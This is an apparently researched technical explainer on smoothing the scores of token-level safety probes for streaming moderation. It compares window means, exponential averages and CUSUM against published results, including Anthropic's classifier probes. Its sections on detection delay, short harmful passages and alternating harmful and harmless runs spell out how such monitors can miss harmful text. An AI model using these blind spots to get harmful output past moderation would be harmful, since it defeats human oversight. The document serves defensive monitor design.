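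The assumption of independent errors matters much more. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, a 16-token window keeps 61% of the variance, and the threshold for the same false positive rate is 4.4. This is above the mean score for harmful text, so the moderator again relies on errors that happen to raise the average above the threshold. A 64-token window lowers the threshold to 1.4, but the delay is 43 tokens instead of 11. Without smoothing, the delay would also exceed 7 tokens, because a low error tends to be followed by more low errors.

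Real errors also include large spikes more often than normally distributed errors would. The EMA reacts more strongly to spikes, so calibration on spiky traffic would set its threshold higher than the window's, which could cancel its advantage. The delays of 4 and 6 tokens therefore justify testing an EMA on real traffic, but they are not enough to expect that it will flag sooner there.

### Weak harm needs a longer window

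The change in the example is easy to detect because the mean logit jumps by 8, or 3.2 standard deviations of a single score. Text that hints at harm without stating it may produce a much smaller jump.

If harmful tokens score 0 on average instead of 4, an unsmoothed score exceeds its threshold only once in 260 harmful tokens. The 16-token window raises a flag after 11 harmful tokens, and the 64-token window after 22. The shortest window length M for which the delay formula holds rises from 2 tokens to 8, because halving the jump in the average score quadruples the required M.

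Research on industrial monitoring shows the same pattern. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, calibrated every chart to give a false alarm once in 370 observations on average. They then looked for the window and the smoothing factor that detected a jump of each size soonest:

| Jump, in standard deviations of one observation | Best window | Best smoothing factor |
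|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.69 |

A moderator usually has to keep false alarms far below one in 370 tokens, so its best windows would be somewhat longer. The trend should still hold, and it means no single window is best for both blatant and subtle harm. A window that is too long for blatant harm may be a less serious mistake than one that is too short for subtle harm. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports that longer windows detected small changes better and delayed the detection of large ones only slightly. In the moderation example, lengthening the window from 4 to 16 tokens adds 3 tokens to the delay in detecting the large jump.

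Knoth and colleagues tested the designs tuned for jumps of 0.6 and 1.5 standard deviations on other jumps, and the EMA had the shortest delay at every size they tried. This agrees with the recalibrated example, which also had independent, bell-shaped noise.

They measured the delay for a change at the hundredth observation, because a change at the start gives a misleading result. Earlier researchers had found that the longest window always detected changes soonest when they were present from the start. This happens because a partly filled window contains no harmless scores to displace. In moderation, a noise-free partial window would flag a reply that is harmful from its first word after one token, whatever the value of M. A test set full of such replies would understate the delay of long windows.

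### Harmful passages shorter than the window

So far the harmful text has continued until the flag. A reply may instead contain one dangerous sentence and then return to harmless material.

If a harmful passage has L tokens, fewer than M, the noise-free window mean rises by only L/M of the full climb. With M = 16 and a threshold of 2, a ten-token passage raises the window mean from −4 to 1 and the matching EMA to 1.7, so the moderator misses the passage with either average. The delay formula therefore also gives the shortest passage that a noise-free average can detect, which is 12 tokens at this threshold. After recalibration, this minimum falls to 6 tokens for the window and 4 for the EMA.

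Repeated runs of harmful tokens don't necessarily trigger a flag. If runs of eight harmful tokens alternate with runs of eight harmless ones, the 16-token mean climbs to 0 and stays there, while the EMA peaks at about 1.9, so neither reaches a threshold of 2. At the recalibrated threshold of −1.33, both flag the first harmful run.

*Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) describes how a moving sum responds to a harmful passage. The sum rises as the passage enters the window, stays level, and falls as the passage leaves. When a passage of L tokens is shorter than the window of M tokens, the level part lasts M − L tokens. A random rise in the scores during that time can still push the average over the threshold, up to M − L tokens after the passage has ended. By then the reader may have seen the whole passage.

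Average delay is a poor measure here because a missed passage has no delay. Noonan recommends comparing methods by probability of detection at a fixed false alarm rate. By this measure, a moving sum does best when its window is as long as the passage.

Wu and Siegmund simulated this 50,000 times for each setting. They counted a detection only if the alarm came before the passage ended, and set the thresholds to allow a false alarm in about 1% of 20-observation stretches:

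| Passage length | Jump, in standard deviations | Window of 10 | Window of 20 | Window of 50 | EMA, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 24% | 32% | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 1 | 88% | 95% | 54% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 55% | 75% | 84% | 81% |

Windows that match the passage's length do best, and a mismatch can cause many missed passages. A 50-token window misses almost half of the 20-token passages, which a 20-token window nearly always detects. The EMA is never the best option, but it stays within 6 percentage points of the best window in every row. Wu and Siegmund recommend it when the passage length is unknown, as it normally is in moderation.

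With a jump of 2 standard deviations, every method in the simulation detected at least 99.8% of the 20-token passages. Moderation requires a much lower false alarm rate than the simulation used, so differences between windows would persist at larger jumps than they do in this table.

*Detection of Intermittent Faults Based on an Optimally Weighted Moving Average T^2* (2020), which studies machine faults that come and go, recommends the shortest window that still guarantees detection, because a longer one only adds delay. To apply this rule, a moderation team could decide on the shortest and weakest harmful passage it must detect, then choose the smallest M that detects it reliably at the calibrated threshold.

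### Gradual onset

Harm may also build up over a sentence or two. A reply might name a substance, then the equipment, and then the procedure. Suppose the mean logit rises linearly from −4 to 4 over 40 tokens, or 0.2 per token.

When the score rises steadily, an average lags it by the weighted mean age of the scores in it, which is 7.5 tokens for both averages at M = 16. With a fixed threshold of 2 and no noise, the unsmoothed score crosses at token 30 and both averages cross at token 38. Smoothing therefore adds a delay of 8 tokens, compared with 11 for a sudden onset at the same threshold.

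Recalibration makes a larger difference than the lag. With the same noise and false positive rate as before, the window delays are:

| M | Threshold | Sudden onset | Gradual onset, from the start of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 6.66 | 7 | 38 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 29 |
| 16 | −1.33 | 6 | 21 |
| 64 | −2.67 | 11 | 29 |

Only the unsmoothed figures, which are mean delays, include noise. Including it in the others would make the gradual-onset flags come a few tokens earlier, with the largest change for M = 4.

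The 16-token window is now the fastest of the four. Its low threshold lets it flag while the text is still mildly suspicious, long before single tokens score high enough to stand out. The 64-token window has an even lower threshold, but it flags later because it still contains too much of the harmless text.

Gradual onset also makes the delay harder to define. An annotator might place the onset at token 20, the middle of the rise. The 16-token window would then have a delay of 1 token and the unsmoothed score a delay of 18 tokens, although neither moderator has changed.

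### After the harm ends

An average also takes time to fall after harmful text ends. If a long harmful passage has raised it to b, the window mean falls below the threshold after slightly more than M·(1 − f) harmless tokens, and the EMA does so after slightly more than ln(f)/ln(1 − α).

For M = 16 and a threshold of 2, recovery takes 5 tokens for the window and 3 for the EMA. At the recalibrated threshold of −1.33, it takes 11 and 9 tokens. For the window, delay and recovery always add up to about M, so lowering the threshold shortens the delay but lengthens recovery. With M = 64 and its recalibrated threshold, the window has a delay of 11 tokens and a recovery time of 54.

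Recovery time matters only if the system keeps generating after a flag, as the production system of Cunningham and colleagues does. Its probe sends high-scoring exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second classifier. If such a system ran the second classifier only while the average stayed above the threshold, a slow recovery would lead to unnecessary checks on harmless text.

Slow recovery can also cause false flags at the start of a reply if the moderator smooths across the prompt and reply together. Some of the probes that Alfano and colleagues compare do this. Suppose the last 16 tokens of a harmful request score 4, and the model answers with a polite refusal that scores −4. The 16-token mean stays above the recalibrated threshold for the first ten tokens of the refusal, so a moderator that acts only on reply tokens would flag the refusal at its first word. Restarting the average at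 the beginning of the reply avoids this, but leaves the reply's opening words with less protection against spikes.

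## Why did Anthropic train with a window mean and run with an exponential average?

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on window means because these performed well and were easy to implement. When the probe monitors live replies, they use an exponential moving average (EMA) because it needs only one stored number. They did not try training with an EMA, and they do not report a value for the smoothing factor α.

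Two earlier Anthropic systems led to this design. A classifier from January 2025 used no averaging, and a probe from later that year used different averaging methods in training and in deployment.

### Training on the highest score so far

The January 2025 system of Sharma and colleagues used a language model with an extra layer that scores the reply after every token.

Developers train such a classifier by comparing its predictions with the label of the whole reply and adjusting it to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The loss here is −ln of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so it is 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 3.0 when it is 5%.

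Sharma and colleagues considered comparing the label at each token with either the current token's probability or the highest probability so far. Using the current token's probability makes training stable because every token contributes its own correction. They found that using the highest probability so far, which matches how a streaming moderator works, improved performance. But it can make training unstable because all corrections go to the highest-scoring token.

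In a harmless reply of 1,000 tokens, a classifier might give token 100 a probability of 95% and every other token 2%. If the loss uses each token's current probability, the spike at token 100 accounts for about 13% of the total. If it uses the highest probability so far, all 901 tokens from the spike onward count as 95%, so the spike accounts for nearly all of the loss.

Their solution was to blend the two:

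prediction = (1 − ω) · current probability + ω · highest probability so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 three quarters of the way through training.

They also checked whether this unsmoothed classifier stopped replies early enough. On 10,000 replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the system blocked 96.7%. They cut each reply that the output classifier had stopped at the token where the score crossed the threshold, then used a language model to check whether the text up to that point was already harmful. It was harmful in 117 of the 10,000 replies (1.17%).

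### A probe trained on whole prompts and run on tokens

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that guarding one Claude model with a smaller one costs about 25% as much as running the guarded model. They tested cheaper alternatives, including probes, on users' prompts but not on replies.

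The researchers trained two of their probes the same way. They averaged the activations over all tokens in each of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons, and then fitted a linear probe to these averages.

The mean-token probe uses the same average when it scores a new prompt. This works badly for long prompts, because a short dangerous passage barely changes the average. If 20 tokens out of 2,000 have a logit of 4 and the rest have −4, the mean is −3.92.

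The EMA probe uses the same learned weights but scores every token separately. It converts each logit to a probability, runs an EMA over the probabilities with α = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose 0.5 because it did best in preliminary experiments. This is very light smoothing, equivalent to a window of three tokens. Starting from 0, four tokens in a row with probabilities near 1 bring the average above 0.9.

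A probe fitted to averages may not suit single tokens, whose activations vary much more. The researchers had to use strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the learned weights small. They set the penalty to 10,000, compared with 100 for probes that read only the last token, and weaker settings could cause numerical problems.

Anthropic compared detection rates across false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% of harmless prompts, on a logarithmic scale that emphasises the low rates. In detection performance, the EMA probe fell between two separate classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. The mean-token probe did worse than a classifier that used 0.6% as much. As a first stage in front of the classifier that used the most compute, the EMA probe cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. About 2,500 of the 6,500 harmful test prompts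 came from people attacking Anthropic's safeguards, but they were attacking other classifiers, so the test doesn't show how well the probe withstands a direct attack.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because the EMA probe differs from the mean-token probe both in averaging over only a few tokens and in taking a maximum.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that taking a maximum has a drawback on long prompts. They retested both designs on requests for help with cyberattacks, using the same α but averaging raw scores instead of probabilities. The prompts used for training and for setting the thresholds were short.

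| Test prompts | Error | Mean-token probe | EMA probe, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts containing an attack | missed | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| Known jailbreaks | missed | 70.5% | 3.0% |
| Long harmless prompts | flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% |

The long harmless prompts had more than 900,000 tokens on average, so a threshold chosen on short text left many chances for a false flag. The EMA probe had an overall error of 8.6%, compared with 6.2% for the mean-token probe, on a measure that weighted false flags on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses.

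### The weighted loss

The 2026 probe of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues differs from the EMA probe mainly in its training. Instead of fitting the probe to one average per prompt, they trained it to make a prediction at nearly every token. For each exchange, training works as follows:

1. Compute a logit z_t for every token.
2. From token 16 onward, average the latest 16 logits to get the window mean m_t.
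3. Convert each m_t to a probability and compute its loss against the label of the exchange.
4. Multiply each loss by a weight and add up the results.

The weight of position t is

w_t = exp(m_t/τ) / Σ exp(m_s/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s that have a full window. This is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The parameter τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The researchers set it to 1.

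This example uses M = 4 for brevity. Eight tokens have raw logits of −4, −4, −4, −4, 4, 4, 4 and 4. The first three positions have no full window, so they get no loss of their own.

| Token | Window mean | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0.03% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.2% | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.6% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 2 | 11.7% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
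| 8 | 4 | 86.5% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

With equal weights, the average loss is 1.40 whichever label is correct. With the softmax weights, it is 0.05 if the exchange is harmful and 3.73 if it is harmless. The softmax weights therefore barely penalize the probe for a low score before the harm appears, but heavily penalize a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. This asymmetry suits streaming moderation because one false flag blocks everything after it.

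The weighting also lets the probe score a harmless opening as harmless when a harmful and a harmless exchange share it, whereas a plain loss pushes the prediction for that opening towards 50%. Suppose the opening makes up half of each exchange, and the probe scores the second half correctly, with window means of 4 in the harmful exchange and −4 in the harmless one. If the opening has a mean of 0, which corresponds to a prediction of 50%, the losses of the two exchanges add up to 0.71 with or without weighting. Lowering the opening's mean to −4 raises the plain total to 2.04 but reduces the weighted total to 0.04.

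These weights are relative, so if every position in a harmful exchange scores −4, all the weights are equal and training pushes all the scores up. The opening gets a negligible weight only once the probe scores some later passage much higher.

A smaller τ concentrates the loss more on the highest score. In the eight-token example, the last position gets 43% of the weight at τ = 4 and more than 99.9% at τ = 0.25. Training with a very small τ is therefore similar to training on the maximum, where a single position receives all the correction. At τ = 1, the neighbouring positions still receive some of it, which may make training more stable.

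Weighting tokens by confidence in either direction (the size of m_t, regardless of sign) would not work. Token 4 would get as much weight as token 8, and training would heavily penalize the probe for correctly treating the opening as harmless.

### Why the weighted loss needs smoothing

Without smoothing, the weighted loss could reward a probe for reacting to a single keyword. In a harmful exchange of 1,000 tokens, if one keyword has a logit of 12 and every other token has −4, the keyword gets 99.99% of the weight and its loss is practically zero. Further training would barely change the probe, even though it has found only one harmful token.

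With averaging over 16 tokens, the highest window mean is −3 and the weighted loss is about 4. To bring one window to a mean of 4 through the keyword alone, training would have to raise the keyword's logit to 124, so it is easier to find other tokens that also indicate harm.

### The switch to an EMA

During training the whole exchange is available at once, so a program can compute all the window means together without a buffer. During a live reply, a window mean would need a buffer of recent scores, but an EMA does not.

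The paper uses α for the weight that combines the logits of two classifiers. This weight is unrelated to smoothing over tokens, and its optimal value was near 0.5 in one experiment.

The best clue to a suitable smoothing factor comes from He and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2026 probe. They trained probes with a 16-token window (M = 16) and ran them with a smoothing factor of 0.1, close to the 0.118 that matches that window. They also tried 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which correspond to windows of about 6, 3 and 2 tokens. Detection got steadily worse as the factor rose, both for their probe and for their version of the 2026 probe. Because 0.1 was the smallest value they tried, a smaller one might have done better.

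This is the opposite of the 2025 result, where 0.5 did best. The earlier probe was trained differently, averaged probabilities instead of logits, and scored only prompts, so there is no reason to expect the same value to be best. A developer who changes the training method should search for α again.

He et al.'s formula for running the probe applies the EMA to window means, but their analysis of individual tokens applies it to raw logits. Smoothing twice delays detection more. For a sudden, noise-free jump from −4 to 4 with a threshold of 2, an EMA with α = 0.1 flags at the 14th harmful token when applied to raw logits and at the 22nd when applied to 16-token means.

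### What the mismatch could change

Training adjusted the probe's weights to keep the window means of harmless text low. The weights stay the same when an exponential average replaces the window mean, but that average can peak higher on the same text.

In the earlier example of a harmless reply, four consecutive tokens score 12 and the others −4. The highest 16-token mean is 0, which gives a loss of 0.69. The matching EMA peaks at 2.3, which would give a loss of 2.4. Training with an EMA would therefore have penalised this cluster more heavily and might have trained the probe to score those tokens lower.

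The mismatch doesn't necessarily cause more false flags. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their evaluation with the EMA and calibrated the threshold to a fixed refusal rate, so a less suitable average raises the threshold instead. If clusters like this one determined the threshold, it would have to be just above 2.3 for the EMA and just above 0 for the window mean. If scores then jumped to 4, the EMA would flag at the 13th harmful token and the window mean at the 9th. On harmless text without such clusters, calibration gives both averages similar low thresholds, and the EMA flags sooner.

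Training and deployment also differ at the start of an exchange. In training, every average covers at least 16 tokens unless the exchange is shorter, but the EMA produces a score from the first token. This probably matters little here, because the probe reads the whole exchange, and the first 15 tokens usually belong to the user's prompt or to text before it.

Kramár and colleagues found that a mismatch between training and use can greatly increase a probe's error or barely change it. One of their probes learns how much weight to give each token in an average over the whole prompt. Its weighted error was 3.5% with that average, but 21.9% when they scored each prompt by its highest token score instead. A probe both trained and scored on maxima had an error of 5.4%. Another probe, designed around ten-token windows, had nearly the same error with its own windows (2.6%) as with single-token maxima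 (2.5%).

Replacing a window mean with an EMA of similar length is a far smaller change than replacing a whole-prompt average with a maximum, so the mismatch probably hurts performance only slightly. To measure the effect directly, one could train a probe with each average, run both probes with both averages, and calibrate all four combinations on the same harmless traffic. The comparison of smoothing factors by He and colleagues doesn't isolate this effect, because a larger factor both reduces the smoothing and moves the EMA further from the training window.

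### The evidence for M = 16

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately. They trained probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using about a quarter of their training exchanges because more data didn't help. For labels, they used probabilities from a larger classifier, though yes-or-no labels worked about equally well.

The test set had about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat exchanges, then measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced a harmful reply without triggering a flag.

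A probe with neither smoothing nor the weighted loss had the highest attack success rate. Adding either lowered it, and adding both lowered it most. The combination also beat training on the highest score so far and the 2025 method of gradually shifting to that score, even though both alternatives used smoothed logits. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call smoothing and the weighted loss "crucial for performance" in the abstract of the conference version. The attack success rate was about 1.4% with activations from all layers of the model.

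Anthropic also tested different window lengths. Performance improved from no smoothing up to a window of about 16 tokens and got worse with much longer windows.

The choice of exactly 16 tokens is less certain. An attack success rate of 1.4% on 7,000 exchanges is about 100 successful attacks, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 percentage points if the exchanges are independent. Attacks by the same person tend to be similar, which widens the margin. A test of this size can show that smoothing over 16 tokens works better than no smoothing if the difference is large, but it may not be able to distinguish 12 tokens from 20.

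A more basic problem with treating 16 as the best amount of smoothing for a live system is that the experiment varied the window used in *training*, while the evaluation used an EMA. The paper doesn't report whether α changed along with M. If α stayed the same, the experiment shows which training window works best with that particular EMA, but not how much smoothing is best in use. If α was adjusted for each M, the result combines the effects of the training window and the EMA.

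The experiment doesn't measure detection delay either, because a flag anywhere in the reply counts as a success. Sharma and colleagues checked truncated replies, which came closer to measuring what users would see.

### The probe as a first stage

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that in the production system, a false alarm from the probe sends the exchange to the second classifier rather than directly causing a refusal. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of what the probe escalated.

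The main gain is less computation. An earlier version used a small language model as the first stage, which accounted for about 77% of the system's computation. Replacing that model with a probe, along with the other changes, cut the total about eightfold. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Escalation also allows a lower threshold, which reduces the delay from smoothing. For example, logits in 1,000-token exchanges might average −4 for harmless tokens and 4 for harmful ones, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 2.5. If escalation lets the probe flag 5.5% of harmless exchanges instead of 0.1%, the threshold for an EMA with α = 0.118 falls from about −1.0 to −1.6. The probe then flags the exchange at the 3rd harmful token instead of the 4th. For weaker harm, with logits averaging 0, it does so at the 8th token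 instead of the 11th.

The probe continues to matter after escalation, because the final score is

0.55 × the probe's logit + 0.45 × the second classifier's logit

If this formula uses the probe's smoothed logit, the smoothing lag can also delay the refusal. Three tokens after a sudden jump from −4 to 4, the EMA has reached only −1.5. If the second classifier already gives a logit of 6, the final score is 1.9, compared with 4.9 if the formula used the probe's newest raw logit.

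## What does the statistics of change detection say about smoothing?

Factory inspectors faced the smoothing problem long before streaming moderation existed. An inspector measures items one after another, the measurements vary at random, and at some unknown moment the machine goes out of adjustment. The inspector wants an alarm soon after that moment and few alarms before it. Statisticians call this quickest change detection. They have proved that, under strict assumptions, the fastest method is a running sum that never falls below zero, rather than a window mean or an exponential moving average (EMA). With the earlier example's logits (averages of −4 and 4, noise of 2.5), this sum flags harm after about 2.6 tokens, compared with about 3 for a four-token window.

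### Run length and delay

The average run length is the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Its inverse is the false alarm rate per observation, so the earlier example's rate of 0.00001 per token gives an average run length of 100,000 tokens. Lucas and Saccucci found that, apart from very short runs, the risk of a false alarm is nearly constant from one observation to the next. A detector with an average run length of 100,000 tokens would therefore falsely flag about 1% of harmless 1,000-token replies.

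The expected detection delay is the detection delay averaged over many changes or, in moderation, over harmful replies.

### Control charts with and without averaging

The oldest method is Walter Shewhart's control chart of 1924, which compares each new measurement with a fixed limit. A moderator that thresholds unsmoothed scores does the same. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that this method maximises the chance of an alarm at the observation where the change happens. But it ignores earlier observations, so it can take a long time to detect a small change.

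Later charts average the measurements. S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart in 1959, and it is simply an EMA with a threshold. Lucas and Saccucci calculated how quickly such charts detect jumps of different sizes. The table gives their mean delays for an average run length of 500, with independent, normally distributed noise:

| Jump, in standard deviations | Best α | Delay, best α | Delay, α = 0.1 | Delay, no smoothing |
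|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 28.7 | 31.3 | 201 |
| 1 | 0.12–0.15 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 0.36–0.37 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0.66–0.70 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.82–0.95 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

As Knoth and colleagues also found, larger jumps call for a larger α. Too little smoothing can delay detection much more than too much. An α of 0.1 is too small for a jump of 4 standard deviations, but it delays detection by only one observation. Leaving out the smoothing when the jump is half a standard deviation delays detection by more than 170 observations.

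The best α also falls as the limit on false alarms gets stricter. For a jump of 2 standard deviations, it drops from about 0.5 at an average run length of 100 to between 0.26 and 0.29 at 5,000. Moderation needs run lengths of 100,000 or more, so an α near 0.1 probably suits jumps between 1 and 2 standard deviations.

Some statisticians choose α by minimising the error in forecasting the next observation, the same measure Nau used to compare averages. For monitoring, Lucas and Saccucci would instead set α for the shifts that the chart has to catch in future, though past data can guide the choice. A moderation team that tuned α only on ordinary traffic would be choosing it for forecasting rather than for detecting shifts.

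### A sum that resets at zero

E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − r)

Here z_t is the newest score and r is a reference value between the harmless and harmful averages. Harmless scores are mostly below r and lower the sum S_t, while harmful scores raise it. The moderator flags the reply when S_t reaches a threshold. With r = 0, scores of −5, 3, −4, 5 and 4 give sums of 0, 3, 0, 5 and 9, so with a threshold of 7.5 the moderator flags the reply at the fifth token.

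The zero floor matters most after a long harmless opening. Without it, 100 tokens at −4 would bring the sum down to −400, and it would take 100 harmful tokens at 4 to raise it back to zero. With the floor, the sum is at or near zero when the harm begins, however long the opening was. Earlier harmless tokens also hold down a window mean, but less severely.

*Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, describes CUSUM as a sliding window of random size, because the sum covers only the scores since the last reset. The window's length therefore depends on the data, and a program needs to store only one number.

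The theory also specifies which score to add up. It should be the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is after the change than before it. For normally distributed scores with averages a and b and standard deviation σ, this is

(b − a)/σ² · (z − (a + b)/2)

In the example, the ratio is 1.28·z, so the best reference is 0, the midpoint of the two averages, and the factor of 1.28 only rescales the threshold. The ratio averages −5.12 on harmless tokens and 5.12 on harmful ones.

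The second figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of harm each harmful token supplies on average. An average run length of 100,000 requires about ln(100,000) = 11.5 units of evidence. The first-order delay is then

ln(100,000)/5.12 ≈ 2.2 tokens

This approximation ignores that the sum moves in steps and usually overshoots the threshold. A fuller calculation, with the threshold at 7.5, gives a mean delay of 2.6 tokens.

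### What the theorems prove

Page designed CUSUM as a practical tool, and the proofs of its optimality came later. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, defined worst-case delay as the mean delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable scores. He proved that as the permitted false alarm rate approaches zero, no method can have a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened this to exact optimality, and Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, proved the exact result in a different way.

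Lorden's worst case is relevant to moderation. If a stretch of exceptionally innocent text scores −12 before the harm starts, then at the threshold calibrated for a 16-token average, the window's delay rises from 6 tokens to 11 and the matching EMA's from 4 to 9. CUSUM's delay doesn't change, because its sum was already at zero.

The theorems assume independent observations, known distributions before and after the change, and a sudden, lasting change. They guarantee the shortest delay only for the jump that the sum was designed for. The following delays are for an average run length of about 100,000 tokens. The CUSUM figures include the effect of noise, while the others are calculated without noise and rounded up.

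| Method | Blatant harm, average logit 4 | Subtle harm, average logit 0 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, r = 0, threshold 7.5 | 2.6 | 17 |
| CUSUM, r = −2, threshold 15.5 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Window, M = 16 | 6 | 11 |
| EMA, α = 0.118 | 4 | 9 |

With r = 0, subtle harm doesn't push the sum upward on average, so the moderator has to wait for a run of high errors. With r = −2, it detects subtle harm about nine tokens sooner and blatant harm about half a token later. This is faster than the 16-token window for both kinds of harm, but only slightly faster than the EMA.

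Lucas and Saccucci similarly saw little practical difference between an EMA and a CUSUM for industrial data, and suggested that considerations other than statistics could decide between them. They matched an EMA with α = 0.133 to a CUSUM designed for jumps of one standard deviation. For that jump, the mean delay was 9.8 observations for the EMA and 9.6 for the CUSUM. The EMA was faster for a jump of a quarter of a standard deviation (114 against 137) and slower for a jump of three standard deviations (2.6 against 2.4). The gap was larger in the worst case, where the EMA took 13.3 observations to detect the one-standard-deviation jump and the CUSUM took 10.4.

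### Where moderation breaks the assumptions

Token scores are correlated, which changes the quantity a detector should add up. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data, in which each log-likelihood ratio accounts for earlier observations. In effect, the detector measures how surprising each new score is given the previous one.

Suppose neighbouring errors in the example have a correlation of 0.9. Given the previous score, the next harmless score has a standard deviation of only 1.1, so a sudden jump of 8 at onset stands out by more than 7 standard deviations. After that, the previous score is also high, and each further harmful token stands out by only 0.7 standard deviations. Nearly all the evidence is at the onset token, which a long average would dilute. Itkin cites a similar finding for hallucinations, where detectors recognised the first token of a false passage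 far more easily than the tokens after it. However, an isolated spike produces the same jump, so relying on the jump would give up the protection that smoothing is meant to provide.

A probe's logit isn't a likelihood ratio for a single token either. The activations at each token already reflect the text before it, so adding up logits can count the same evidence many times. The formula for setting the threshold from the run length then no longer holds, and developers have to set it by counting flags on harmless replies, as they would for an average.

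Spikes also cause false flags for the same reason. In the harmless reply with logits of −4 and one spike of 12, the CUSUM with r = 0 jumps to 12 and flags. Under normally distributed noise, flagging would be right, because a harmless token would almost never score 12. A real classifier may occasionally give harmless tokens such scores, and the correct log-likelihood ratio would then give those scores much less weight. A developer could approximate this by capping each addition at half the threshold, so that no isolated token can cause a flag.

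Harm can also build up gradually. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the CUSCORE, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, point out that control-chart research has concentrated on constant shifts, although changes that vary over time are common in practice. If the average logit rises from −4 to 4 over 40 tokens, CUSUM has no advantage over the 16-token window. The window flags at token 21, while a noise-free CUSUM flags at token 22 with r = −2 and at token 29 with r = 0.

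The most serious problem may be that harmless text has no single distribution. If a lecture on virology has an average logit of −1 instead of −4, the CUSUM with r = 0 gives a false alarm about every 75 tokens instead of every 100,000. With r = −2, the sum rises by about 1 per token and flags the lecture within a few sentences. The 16-token averages also flag it, because −1 is above their calibrated threshold.

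### Sequential tests on language-model text

Itkin tested CUSUM on 2,700 real model outputs from RAGTruth, a collection in which people had marked the hallucinated passages. The detectors used 33 features per token, such as the generating model's log-probabilities. Itkin estimated the divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens at 3.5 units. At an average run length of 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is therefore ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens.

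The measured delays were much longer:

| Detector | Mean delay when it caught the onset, in tokens | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, single tokens | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, single tokens | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

Adding CUSUM to the recurrent network shortened the delay by 2 tokens, but the detector also caught fewer onsets, and those it missed may have been the ones that were slow to detect. At a run length of 200, adding CUSUM reduced the delay from 14.0 to 13.3 tokens and raised the share of onsets caught from 27% to 32%. If a missed onset counts as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the mean delay at a run length of 100 was between 56 and 66 tokens.

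Itkin also broke down the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens by source. Better token scores from an improved classifier accounted for 12.9 tokens, almost three times the 4.5 from the running sum. The remaining 1.9, from the recurrent network's use of context, were within the margin of error.

The large gap to the minimum has a similar explanation. The network's score carried 0.78 units of usable evidence per token, less than a quarter of the estimated 3.5. Rescaling the score can't change this figure, since the threshold rescales with it. Neither adding features nor using a training objective that penalised noisy scores improved detection.

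These results come from a very lenient setting, where an average run length of 100 tokens allows roughly one false alarm per text, since the texts averaged about 120 tokens. At the run length of 100,000 used in the moderation example, 0.78 units per token would give a first-order delay of ln(100,000)/0.78, or about 15 tokens. The hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so many would end before the sum reached its threshold. The theory's assumption that a change lasts can therefore matter a great deal, although harmful instructions may run longer and a safety probe may separate them better.

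A sequential test also can't make up for a score that measures the wrong thing. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) tries to detect replies in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. A sequential test based on the model's token probabilities raised an alarm on 63% of healthy streams but only 42% of confident loops. The streams were synthetic, but the cause is general. A model in a loop can be highly confident of each repeated token, so a test for low confidence misses the loop.

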